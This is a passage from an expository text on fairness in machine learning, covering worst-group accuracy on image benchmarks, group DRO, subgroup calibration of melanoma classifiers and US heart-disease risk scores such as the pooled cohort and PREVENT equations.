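With reweighting, larger models had a lower average error but a much higher worst-group error. With ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, larger models also had a lower average error, but worst-group error was high at every size. The study therefore shows that increasing model size can undo the benefit of reweighting, but not that it makes an ordinarily trained classifier worse for rare groups.

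### Memorising the exceptions

A large model can fit the training images perfectly in more than one way. It can learn to recognise the birds, or it can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions, using details that identify individual training images but don't help with new ones. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising.

They tested this on simulated data with 3,000 examples, of which 300 were exceptions. The reliable features were noisy enough that a rule using them alone would mislabel about 16% of examples, or roughly 480, while the shortcut features had almost no noise. A model that relies on the shortcut therefore has to memorise about 300 examples, compared with 480 for one that relies on the reliable features. As expected, large models did well on the majority groups and badly on the exceptions. Their worst-group error was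 about 55%, and the best small model's was 28.5%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut features with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

Two properties of the data determined whether larger models did worse on the worst group. The first was the majority's share of the examples. When the shortcut was wrong as often as it was right, a model using it would have had to memorise 1,500 examples, and larger models did better on the worst group. The second was how noisy the shortcut was compared with the reliable features. Small models did better only when the shortcut was at least as informative as those features.

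They proved a version of this argument for a simplified linear model. Memorising an example requires an extra weight, and training selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it doesn't. If the majority is at least 2,000 times the size of the minority and the shortcut is precise enough, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A small model can stay below one quarter under similar conditions.

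The argument also explains why reweighting stops working once a model fits every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so multiplying it by 62 changes very little. Discarding images from the larger groups changes the solution because the model has fewer majority examples to memorise. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 images, 56 per group, yet larger models then had lower average and worst-group errors. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, both lower than the small reweighted model's.

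Sagawa and colleagues warn that shortcuts in real data may not be less noisy than the features that define the class. A network might also rely on the background because the background is easier to learn than a bird's shape.

### When larger models help

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined ordinary training more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varying the depth and width of several families of image and text models, some pretrained and some trained from scratch. Larger models never did significantly worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, larger pretrained models did better, and going from 18 to 152 layers reduced worst-group error by about 18%. On CelebA, size made little difference. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset.

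These results are compatible with the 2020 study, which also found that larger networks did no harm under ordinary training. But they don't mean ordinary training is adequate. Pham and colleagues report that its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 39.5%, and they recommend methods that use group labels whenever those are available.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of model size depends on how developers balance the classes. They took pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained them further. With suitable balancing, increasing model size raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 12 points when the models fitted the training data perfectly, and by up to 40 points when they did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing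 size either had no effect on that accuracy or lowered it.

The right way to balance the training data depends on which groups are rare. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until the two classes are equal in size also cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the same method works well because the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and loses no images.

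The way developers choose a model can also lower its worst-group accuracy. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below the best available, and 30.9 points below on one set of chest X-rays. Stopping at the highest accuracy for the worst class, which requires no group labels, left it only 1.8 points below. Pretraining on larger and more varied datasets also consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

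### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. The 2019 study that introduced Waterbirds adapted it to large neural networks. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(R_\theta, Y) \mid G = g\bigr].$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses thus have more influence until their losses fall. Reweighting by group size instead fixes the weights in advance, even though a group's size may not match how hard it is to learn.

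Group DRO has the same difficulty with models that fit the training data perfectly, since no group has a loss left to reduce. On CelebA, it initially had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by testing, because models overfit small groups more. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. After tuning, the three methods compared as follows:

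| Accuracy, average / worst group | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO raises accuracy on the worst group by 27.7 points and lowers average accuracy by 3.5. The trade looks less favourable when counted in images. Among 1,000 images with the training set's mix, mistakes rise from 30 to 65. About 12 of the 1,000 images show waterbirds on land, and if these are the worst group, mistakes about them fall from about four to about one. Whether that is worth 35 extra mistakes overall depends on how serious each mistake is and whether the rare group will stay rare.

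The method also requires developers to know the groups. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related trait, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant traits, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% of ordinary training with the same penalty. When Yang and colleagues gave the method no background labels on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training.

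### High worst-group accuracy with poor calibration

The groups in these studies combine a label with a background, so every image in a group has the same label. A predictor would be calibrated on the 56 waterbirds on land, for example, only if it gave each a probability of 1 of being a waterbird. It makes more sense to check calibration for each background.

Of the 1,241 training images with water backgrounds, 85.2% show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the 3,554 with land backgrounds. A predictor that gives these two probabilities based only on the background is perfectly calibrated for both backgrounds in the training population. But with a threshold of 50%, it mislabels every waterbird on land.

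Conversely, a classifier can be accurate on every group and still be wrong about most of the images to which it gives a particular label. Suppose it labels 93% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 images with the training mix, it labels 11 of the 12 waterbirds on land as waterbirds, along with 51 of the 730 landbirds on land. Only 18% of the land images it labels "waterbird" show a waterbird. This percentage is called precision, and like calibration it describes the outcomes of cases that got the same prediction. Worst-group accuracy describes the predictions for cases with the same outcome, so it is closer to separation, the criterion related to equal error rates. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision across models, and they warn against judging medical classifiers by worst-group accuracy alone.

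Weighting the groups equally also changes the population that the model's probabilities describe. In the reweighted data, half of the images on each background show waterbirds. If a bird is too blurred to identify, the best estimate of the probability that it is a waterbird is therefore 50% on either background. In the original data, it is 85.2% on water and 1.6% on land. A model trained with equal weights would need recalibrating before anyone used its probabilities on the original mix.

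Ignoring the background is the better choice if the correlation will disappear. In the test set, 22% of images on each background show waterbirds, so the background predictor's waterbird probabilities are 63 points too high on water backgrounds and 21 points too low on land backgrounds. The theorem that large networks become multicalibrated does not rule this out, because it applies only to the population the training data came from.

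### Vision-language models in 2026

Many current classifiers start from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions from the web. These models can classify an image without further training by finding the description, such as "a photo of a compact car", that matches it best. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

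They measured overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows a city or country car against a city or country background, with another object such as a traffic light or a cow. A country car may therefore appear with two misleading clues, such as a city background and a traffic light. The table gives rank correlations across models, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both measures and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

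| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on rare groups, but the correlation was clear only when there was one misleading feature and was weak when there were two. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Because ImageNet is a different task, these correlations don't show how average and worst-group accuracy are related on the same images.

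Larger models also tend to have more training data, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only size varied. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. Size therefore seems to have no consistent effect on worst-group accuracy there, although the average alone suggests that it does harm. Associations in the web data are a more likely cause of the falls than memorised exceptions, which cannot explain them because the models never trained on UrbanCars.

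The quality of the training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% for the worst group on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. The paper attributes the whole gap to filtering, although the models may also differ in design. Comparisons that held the design constant also tended to favour larger and better-filtered datasets.

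Waterbirds has become much easier. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trained CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP2, to ignore backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land. Older methods remain competitive when the training set includes some waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), group DRO with a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% and an average accuracy of 93.4%, almost the same as in 2019. Refitting only the network's last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% and an average of 93.3%.

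A high score on Waterbirds may not carry over to other images, even of the same groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group, which notably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods. Factors other than the background can also cause an accuracy gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) looked at which parts of an image CLIP relied on and concluded that an earlier benchmark's split into easy and hard images was not a sound test of reliance on backgrounds.

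### Subgroup calibration in skin cancer classifiers

Work on spurious correlations still rarely measures calibration. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for instance, reports the usual worst-group and average accuracy. Medical imaging provides better evidence, because doctors may act on the predicted probability itself.

*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examines the three best entries in a 2020 melanoma detection contest with 3,308 teams. The winner combined 18 networks, each trained five times, and had an AUC of 0.949. The paper compares the three entries with a single 18-layer network and tests them, without retraining, on 10,982 contest images and 603 images from a New York cancer centre.

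They looked for miscalibrated groups by sex, age and, on the New York images, skin tone, including combinations of these. Their test resembled the auditors in the theory of multicalibration. They used one part of the data to train models that predict the classifier's errors from patient details and the classifier's internal features. They used the other part to check whether those predictions matched the actual errors closely enough to reveal a group whose predicted risk was wrong by more than a set tolerance.

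The contest entries separated melanomas from harmless lesions better than earlier methods, but they often overestimated risk and were poorly calibrated on new data. Whether the test found miscalibration depended on which patient details it included. The contest entries lost their advantage on data with risk factors that the models had not encountered, where they did about as well as the simple network.

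The New York patients were older than the contest patients, and the sample contained only 95 melanomas, too few to estimate calibration precisely in small groups. It also had too few people with darker skin to assess whether the winning model's predicted risks are right for them.

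## Heart-disease risk scores: calibration at the treatment threshold

In the United States, doctors use a patient's predicted risk of heart attack and stroke to decide whether to recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. National guidelines specify the risk levels at which to recommend one. Who gets treated in a group therefore depends on how well the predictor is calibrated for that group at those levels. The predictor's average error over all patients does not show how good that calibration is.

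### The pooled cohort equations

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the pooled cohort equations in 2013. The equations estimate the chance that an adult aged 40 to 79 without cardiovascular disease will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. They use age, total and HDL cholesterol, blood pressure and its treatment, diabetes and smoking. Black women, white women, Black men and white men each have their own equation, and doctors used the white equations for patients of other races. Each equation has the form

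$$R = 1 - S^{\exp(\eta - \bar\eta)},$$

where $\eta$ is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, $\bar\eta$ is its average in the data for that group, and $S$ is the share of people with an average score who go ten years without an event. For white men, $S$ is 0.914, so a man with an average score has a risk of 8.6%.

Under the 2019 guideline, doctors were to consider a moderate- or high-intensity statin at a risk of 7.5% to 20% and a high-intensity statin above 20%. Between 5% and 7.5%, treatment was an option for some patients. These thresholds are based on randomised trials and mark levels at which the expected benefit of lower cholesterol exceeds the harm from side effects.

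The equations usually overestimate risk, by different amounts for different groups. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* compares predicted and observed risks in two populations. In data pooled from research cohorts, the predictions were too high by 22% for white women and 48% for Black men, with the other two groups in between. Among patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, the excess ranged from 68% for white women to 125% for Black men.

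If these percentages also hold near the threshold, doctors who apply the 7.5% rule treat the groups at different levels of actual risk. In the research cohorts, they would start treating white women at an actual risk of 6.1% and Black men at 5.1%. In the Californian data, the figures would be 4.5% and 3.3%. Recalibrating the equations brought predictions closer to observed risks for every group except white women, but did not change the C-index, which is the counterpart of AUC for events that happen over time.

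### Errors near the threshold and far from it

The following invented example has four sets of 100 patients and a treatment threshold of 7.5%.

| True risk | Predicted risk | Squared error of the prediction | Treated? | Should be treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.0004 | No | No |
| 6% | 8% | 0.0004 | Yes | No |
| 9% | 7% | 0.0004 | No | Yes |
| 30% | 22% | 0.0064 | Yes | Yes |

The patients at 30% have by far the largest error, and correcting their predictions would remove 84% of the excess squared error, but they would get a statin either way. Correcting the two middle rows would remove only 11% of the excess but change the treatment of 200 people. A developer trying to lower average error therefore gains most from the correction that changes no one's treatment.

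If the 6% row consists of men and the 9% row of women, doctors who apply the same threshold to everyone treat men whose risk is lower than that of the women they leave untreated. A calibration measure that averages over all risk levels can miss this.

### Two fairness adjustments, measured at the threshold

A preprint posted on medRxiv in 2021 proposed measuring calibration at the treatment threshold itself. For a threshold $t$ and a group $g$, the threshold calibration error is

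$$\text{TCE}_g(t) = t - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = t,\, G = g].$$

If 5% of the women with a predicted risk of 7.5% have an event, the error for women is +2.5 percentage points. The error is positive when the model overestimates risk at the threshold and negative when it underestimates it.

The researchers used records of 25,619 people from six long-running cohort studies, including most of the studies behind the original equations. They trained a logistic regression on the same characteristics plus body mass index, race, sex and all pairwise interactions. They compared two fairness adjustments, using the four groups of the pooled cohort equations. Group recalibration fits a separate correction curve to the finished predictions for each group. The other adjustment penalises the model during training if error rates differ between groups at the 7.5% or 20% threshold. The false positive rate is the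 share of people without an event whom the model puts above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of people with an event whom it puts below. Equalized odds means that both rates are equal across groups.

| Percentage points | Unadjusted | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at 7.5%, everyone | +1.2 | −0.1 | +3.3 |
| Spread between groups at 7.5% | 0.4 | below 0.4 | 1.1 |
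| Error at 20%, everyone | +0.6 | 0.0 | −23.6 |
| Spread between groups at 20% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

(The spread is the standard deviation of the four groups' errors.)

Group recalibration improved calibration for every group at 7.5%, where most decisions to start a statin arise, but it also widened the spread in false negative rates from 2.0 to 3.8 points. At 20%, it made calibration worse for some groups. The error for Black men went from +3.3 to −7.1 points (confidence interval −19.6 to +0.8). The researchers attribute this to the small number of high-risk people in the recalibration sample of 2,562. The shape of the correction curve may also contribute. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* cites earlier work showing that a standard correction curve can be adequate at a threshold if the error there resembles the error across most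 of the data. Few patients have a risk of 20%, so the curve is fitted mostly to the errors of people at lower risk.

The equalized odds penalty reduced the spread in false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points, but it did so by distorting the predictions. Among people whose predicted risk was 20%, about 44% had an event. A doctor who used this model to follow the guideline would give high-intensity statins only to people at more than twice the intended risk. Despite these errors, the AUC fell only from 0.827 to 0.822.

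The study also tested a revised version of the pooled cohort equations that other researchers had published. Across the whole population, this version had a calibration error of 0.0 points at the 7.5% threshold, compared with 1.2 for the new unadjusted model. But its spread between groups was 1.8 points, compared with 0.4 for the new model. Checking the threshold error only for the whole population would therefore have favoured the model with larger differences between groups.

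### Correcting hundreds of subpopulations

Four groups are few enough to correct one by one. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues worked with hundreds of groups, defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Using records from Clalit, Israel's largest health fund, they tested the pooled cohort equations on 1,021,041 patients and FRAX, a score for fracture risk, on 1,116,324.

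They measured calibration-in-the-large, a ratio that compares a group's average predicted risk with its observed rate and equals 1 when the two match. After an adjustment to local data, the ratio for the whole population was 1.01 for the heart score and 0.99 for FRAX. A conference version of the study from 2019 gives the distribution across subpopulations:

| | 20% of groups below | 20% of groups above |
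|---|---|---|
| Heart score, before correction | 0.81 | 1.49 |
| Heart score, after | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| FRAX, before | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| FRAX, after | 0.95 | 1.03 |

The correction was adapted from the multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. In the journal version, it reduced the ratio's variance across groups by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for FRAX.

The correction hardly changed overall performance. In the conference version, AUC rose by 0.12% for the heart score and 0.31% for FRAX. The correction therefore did not worsen the ranking of patients, but AUC and squared error are both insensitive to group errors of this size. If everyone has a true risk of 5%, and the predictions are 7.5% in some groups and 2.5% in the others, these errors add 0.0006 to a Brier score of 0.0475, an increase of 1.3%.

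*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review, reports that Barda and colleagues evaluated the correction on 30% of the patients, whom the algorithm had never seen, and ignored groups with fewer than 5,000 members. In a group of 5,000 with a true risk of 5%, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so the algorithm had little noise to fit. However, all the data came from one health fund. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, partly addresses this limitation. It tested multiaccuracy, a weaker standard that requires only the average error in each group to be close to zero. The researchers corrected predictions in one population and evaluated them in another, simulating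 changes of place and time in one experiment and migration in the other. In the new populations, the average error of the calibration ratios fell by 71.8% and the variance of the ratios fell by 70.7%.

Correcting only overall calibration can worsen differences in calibration between groups. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, applying the same adjustment to everyone's probabilities improved overall calibration but widened the gaps between groups, notably by sex and housing instability.

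The algorithm has no information about why a group's predictions are wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* objects to correcting a model without asking why, and cites the Framingham heart score, which researchers have adjusted for Japanese American men, Native American women and other groups without discussing why it failed for them. A score might look too high for a group only because doctors already prescribe its members statins more often, which reduces their heart disease. Lowering the score could then put future patients below the treatment threshold and deny them statins.

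### Race as an input

The pooled cohort equations can give different risks to patients who differ only in race. A 55-year-old man who doesn't smoke or have diabetes, with total cholesterol of 213, HDL cholesterol of 50 and untreated blood pressure of 120, gets a risk of 5.3% if he is white and 6.1% if he is Black. At age 61 with the same readings, his risk is about 9% if he is white and about 8% if he is Black, because predicted risk rises more steeply with age in the equation for white men.

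The statistical case for including race is that leaving it out generally miscalibrates a score if patients with the same features have different risks depending on their race. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients of a Southern Californian health system after surgery for colorectal cancer. About 53% were white, 22% Hispanic, 13% Black, and 12% Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. A model without race and ethnicity was less well calibrated for the minority groups than for white patients. Among patients whose cancer returned, it failed to flag 12.0% of the Hispanic patients and 3.1% of the white patients. Adding race and ethnicity improved calibration and changed these rates to 9.2% and 7.9%.

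The gap between the two rates shrank from 8.9 points to 1.3, but 4.8 points of the reduction came from missing more recurrences among white patients, and only 2.8 from missing fewer among Hispanic patients. The change may still be an improvement if the first model had overestimated white patients' risk and sent too many of them for extra tests. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 6.0% to 18.6% for the first model's rate for Hispanic patients. Separate models for each group did not help further, probably because the groups were small. The calibration results are better evidence for including race than the error rates are.

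Other developers have kept ethnicity as an input. QRISK3 and QR4, two British heart-risk scores, include ethnicity and deprivation, and their developers checked calibration by subgroup, according to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*. FRAX, a fracture-risk score, has separate US versions by race. Kanis, Harvey and Lorentzon (2024) defended these versions in *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, a reply to a task force on fracture algorithms.

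Those who would leave race out of the score argue that it is a social category standing in for causes such as poverty, discrimination and access to care. Including race can lead doctors to treat the effects of race as biological and fixed. It also assigns a group's average experience to members who may not share it. Measuring the causes directly would avoid both problems. Northwestern University's *New AHA equations predict heart disease risk younger and without using race* (2023) presents leaving race out of the American Heart Association's newer score as a matter of health equity.

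Racial categories may also be too broad to ensure calibration. The pooled cohort equations used race and still overestimated risk most for Black men. A single category for Asian Americans would combine people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin, and the error in one risk score can differ considerably among these groups.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much race still helps predict heart disease once a score includes better measures of health and circumstances. If it doesn't help, developers can leave it out without worsening any group's calibration. Otherwise, they have to either accept worse calibration for some groups or use race despite the objections, unless they can find the causes the score is missing.

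### The PREVENT equations

The American Heart Association's newer score is PREVENT, short for Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues derived it from the records of 3.3 million adults in 25 datasets and tested it on another 3.3 million in 21 datasets (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2024). It has separate equations for women and men but doesn't use race. It adds a measure of kidney function, covers ages 30 to 79, and also predicts heart failure. Doctors can add two laboratory measurements and an index of social deprivation based on the patient's postcode. Together these raised the C-index by only 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men.

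Khan and colleagues measured calibration by sorting people into tenths by predicted risk and fitting a line to the observed rates. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that observed risk rises more slowly than predicted risk. In the test datasets, the median slope was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men. Although both medians were close to 1, for each sex a quarter of the datasets had slopes below 0.81.

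PREVENT is better calibrated than the pooled cohort equations. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) found this in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, using survey data that represent 172.9 million Americans, although they could check the predictions only against deaths. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, compared the scores by race and ethnicity in a Northern Californian health system. In every group, the older equations had calibration slopes significantly below 1, and PREVENT, which leaves out race, had slopes closer to 1. The two scores ranked patients about equally well, as measured by the C-index.

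These are PREVENT's slopes for heart attack and stroke among 361,778 patients:

| | Patients | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 193,337 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) |
| Black | 12,134 | 1.21 (1.10–1.33) |
| Hispanic | 40,897 | 1.03 (0.96–1.10) |
| Asian | 81,424 | 0.86 (0.80–0.92) |
| – Indian | 25,182 | 1.01 (0.94–1.08) |
| – Chinese | 24,313 | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) |
| – Filipino | 11,539 | 0.71 (0.62–0.80) |

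Yan and colleagues interpreted slopes above 1 as underestimated risk and slopes below 1 as overestimated risk. The underestimation was greatest for Black patients. They found that Filipino and Mexican American patients had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol and rates of diabetes, but PREVENT overestimated risk for the Filipino patients and was about right for the Mexican American patients. Something outside the score's inputs must explain the difference in risk.

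Predictions for a subgroup can be biased even when the slope is near 1, because adding two points to everyone's prediction leaves the slope unchanged. The slope for Asian Indian patients was nearly perfect, yet their average predicted risk differed significantly from the observed rate. Across the Asian subgroups, predicted risk exceeded observed risk by 6% to 34%.

The observed rates may be too low for a fair comparison with the ten-year predictions. For Hispanic patients, the study's observed risk of 3.5% equals the share with a recorded event during an average follow-up of 7.7 years. At the same yearly rate, the ten-year risk would be about 4.4%, well above the prediction of roughly 3.5%. The same adjustment would cut the 34% overprediction for Chinese patients by more than half. Follow-up was similar in length for most groups, so the adjustment affects the overall gap between predicted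 and observed risk more than the differences between groups.

### PREVENT in the 2026 guidelines

In March 2026, the two heart associations replaced their cholesterol guideline. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* uses PREVENT for decisions about starting treatment. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the new rules for adults aged 30 to 79 with moderately raised cholesterol. Treatment is reasonable at a ten-year risk of 3% to 5% after a discussion with the patient, recommended from 5%, and more intensive from 10%. When the decision is uncertain, doctors can scan the heart's arteries for calcium.

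Most of the reduction in the treatment thresholds offsets PREVENT's lower predictions rather than expanding treatment. According to the American Heart Association, PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% below those of the older equations, and about as many adults reach 3% on PREVENT as reached 5% before. On that basis, a patient at the old 7.5% threshold would typically score between 3.8% and 4.5% on PREVENT, slightly below the new level for a firm recommendation. The guideline also recommends treatment on other grounds, such as diabetes after age 40. *New guidelines expand use of drugs to lower cholesterol* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) cites an estimate that the guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs for 87.5 million Americans, 56% of those aged 30 to 79.

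Smaller errors now matter more, since the category from 3% to 5% is only two points wide. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used multicalibration with a tolerance of one percentage point, half the width of that category. In the Californian data, PREVENT's predictions for Chinese patients were 34% too high on average. If the same were true at a prediction of 5%, their actual risk would be 3.7%, and doctors would recommend statins to patients who should only have a discussion under the guideline.

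One reason the guideline's table on PREVENT gives for omitting race is that, according to the American Heart Association, race and ethnicity did not add predictive value. If that judgement rests on an overall measure such as the C-index, it does not show whether the score is calibrated for each group. Asian patients made up about 2.5% of the test data, so a bias of two percentage points in the predicted risk for all of them would add only 0.00001 to the overall mean squared error.

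*Hyperlipidemia* (Carter, 2026), a review for family doctors published in November, recommends using validated calculators and still names the older pooled cohort equations alongside PREVENT.

### The benefit to each group

Calibration, error rates and overall accuracy can each favour a different model. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, propose choosing the model whose decisions do the most good for each group. Their measure is net benefit, which counts treated patients who would have had an event as gains and treated patients who would not as losses:

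$$NB = P(R \ge t,\, Y = 1) - \frac{t^*}{1-t^*}\,P(R \ge t,\, Y = 0).$$

Here $t$ is the threshold applied to the predictions and $t^*$ is the true risk at which benefit and harm balance. With $t^* = 7.5\%$, the fraction is 0.081, so one useful treatment makes up for about twelve unnecessary ones.

Treating a set of people whose true risk is $q$ adds $(q - t^*)/(1 - t^*)$ per person to net benefit. In the four-row example, this is −0.016 for the patients at 6%, +0.016 for those at 9% and +0.243 for those at 30%. Over all 400 patients, the flawed predictor's net benefit is 0.057 and the best possible is 0.065. Correcting the errors at 6% and 9% would close the whole gap, while correcting the large error at 30% would add nothing. A wrong decision loses little net benefit when the true risk is close to the threshold, so the most harmful errors are those that put someone whose true risk is far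 from the threshold on the wrong side of it.

If a model is calibrated for every group and treatment has the same benefits and harms in each, the same threshold is best for all of them. A miscalibrated model can still be useful. If treatment should start at a true risk of 7.5%, and a prediction of 10% corresponds to that risk in one group, doctors can treat patients in that group whose predictions are 10% or higher, provided that higher predictions always mean higher risks. Forcing error rates to be equal across groups generally moves some group's effective threshold away from its best value, as happened with the equalized odds penalty in the preprint.

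Pfohl and colleagues tested this argument on ten-year heart risk, with groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and conditions such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. They compared ordinary training, using either one model for everyone or one per group, with two kinds of fairness method. The first penalizes differences between groups in error rates, AUC or loss. The second, group DRO, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Typically, no group got more net benefit from the fairness methods than from ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

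The result depends on Pfohl and colleagues' assumptions that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion and that there are enough statins for everyone who qualifies. A hospital programme with too few places could not treat everyone above the best threshold. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that the records measure the outcome equally well in every group, which fails, for example, when a developer predicts the cost of care instead of the need for it.

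### Performance gaps between groups

Unequal performance can occur even when every prediction is right. Suppose a person's risk is either 5% or 15%, depending only on age, and the threshold is 7.5%. Group P is mostly young, with 80% of its members at 5%. Group Q is mostly old, with 80% at 15%. A perfect predictor gives these results:

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| People with an event whom the predictor flags | 43% | 92% |
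| People without an event whom it flags | 18% | 78% |

The predictor gives people of the same age the same correct risk in both groups. Because the groups differ in age, it still misses more than half of group P's events and flags most of group Q's healthy members, and an auditor could conclude from either error rate that it fails that group. If the auditor weights group Q's members so that its ages match group P's, the groups no longer differ in either error rate.

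Pfohl and colleagues (2025) recommend using this kind of weighting alongside the usual comparisons of performance by group. If the groups differ only in their mix of features, weighting by those features should make a perfect predictor's performance equal across groups. If people with the same features have different risks in different groups, a gap can remain even for a perfect predictor that uses group membership. In that case it makes more sense to check calibration by group, by comparing the groups' outcomes among people with the same prediction.

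Equal error rates are a reliable sign of good prediction only if the groups differ in how common the disease is but have the same distribution of features among patients with the disease, and the same distribution among patients without it. Even then, error rates are equal only if the model ignores group membership. A model that uses membership correctly assigns a higher risk to members of the group in which the disease is more common, so its error rates are unequal.

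All these checks can mislead if the people in the data differ from those the model will be used for. If inclusion in the data depends only on group membership or features the model uses, the best predictor for each group stays calibrated in the wider population. But if inclusion also depends on the outcome, a model that is calibrated for each group in the data may not be calibrated for those groups elsewhere. This is a concern for the Californian test of PREVENT, where Yan and colleagues excluded 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise eligible patients because a measurement such as cholesterol was missing. Doctors may order such tests more often for patients who seem likely to develop heart disease, and this tendency may differ between groups.

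## Health spending: insurer payments and places in a care programme

Public programmes also use predictions of how much patients will cost to decide how much to pay insurers, and hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care. If the predictions are too low for some group, insurers lose money on its members. Even when the predictions are right for every group, choosing patients by cost can miss those who need the most help, because they aren't always the ones who cost the most.

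### Paying insurers by predicted spending

Medicare is the US public programme for older and disabled people. About half of the people it covers are in private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member. If it paid the same amount for everyone, insurers would profit from healthy members and lose money on sick ones. Risk adjustment raises or lowers each payment according to the member's predicted spending.

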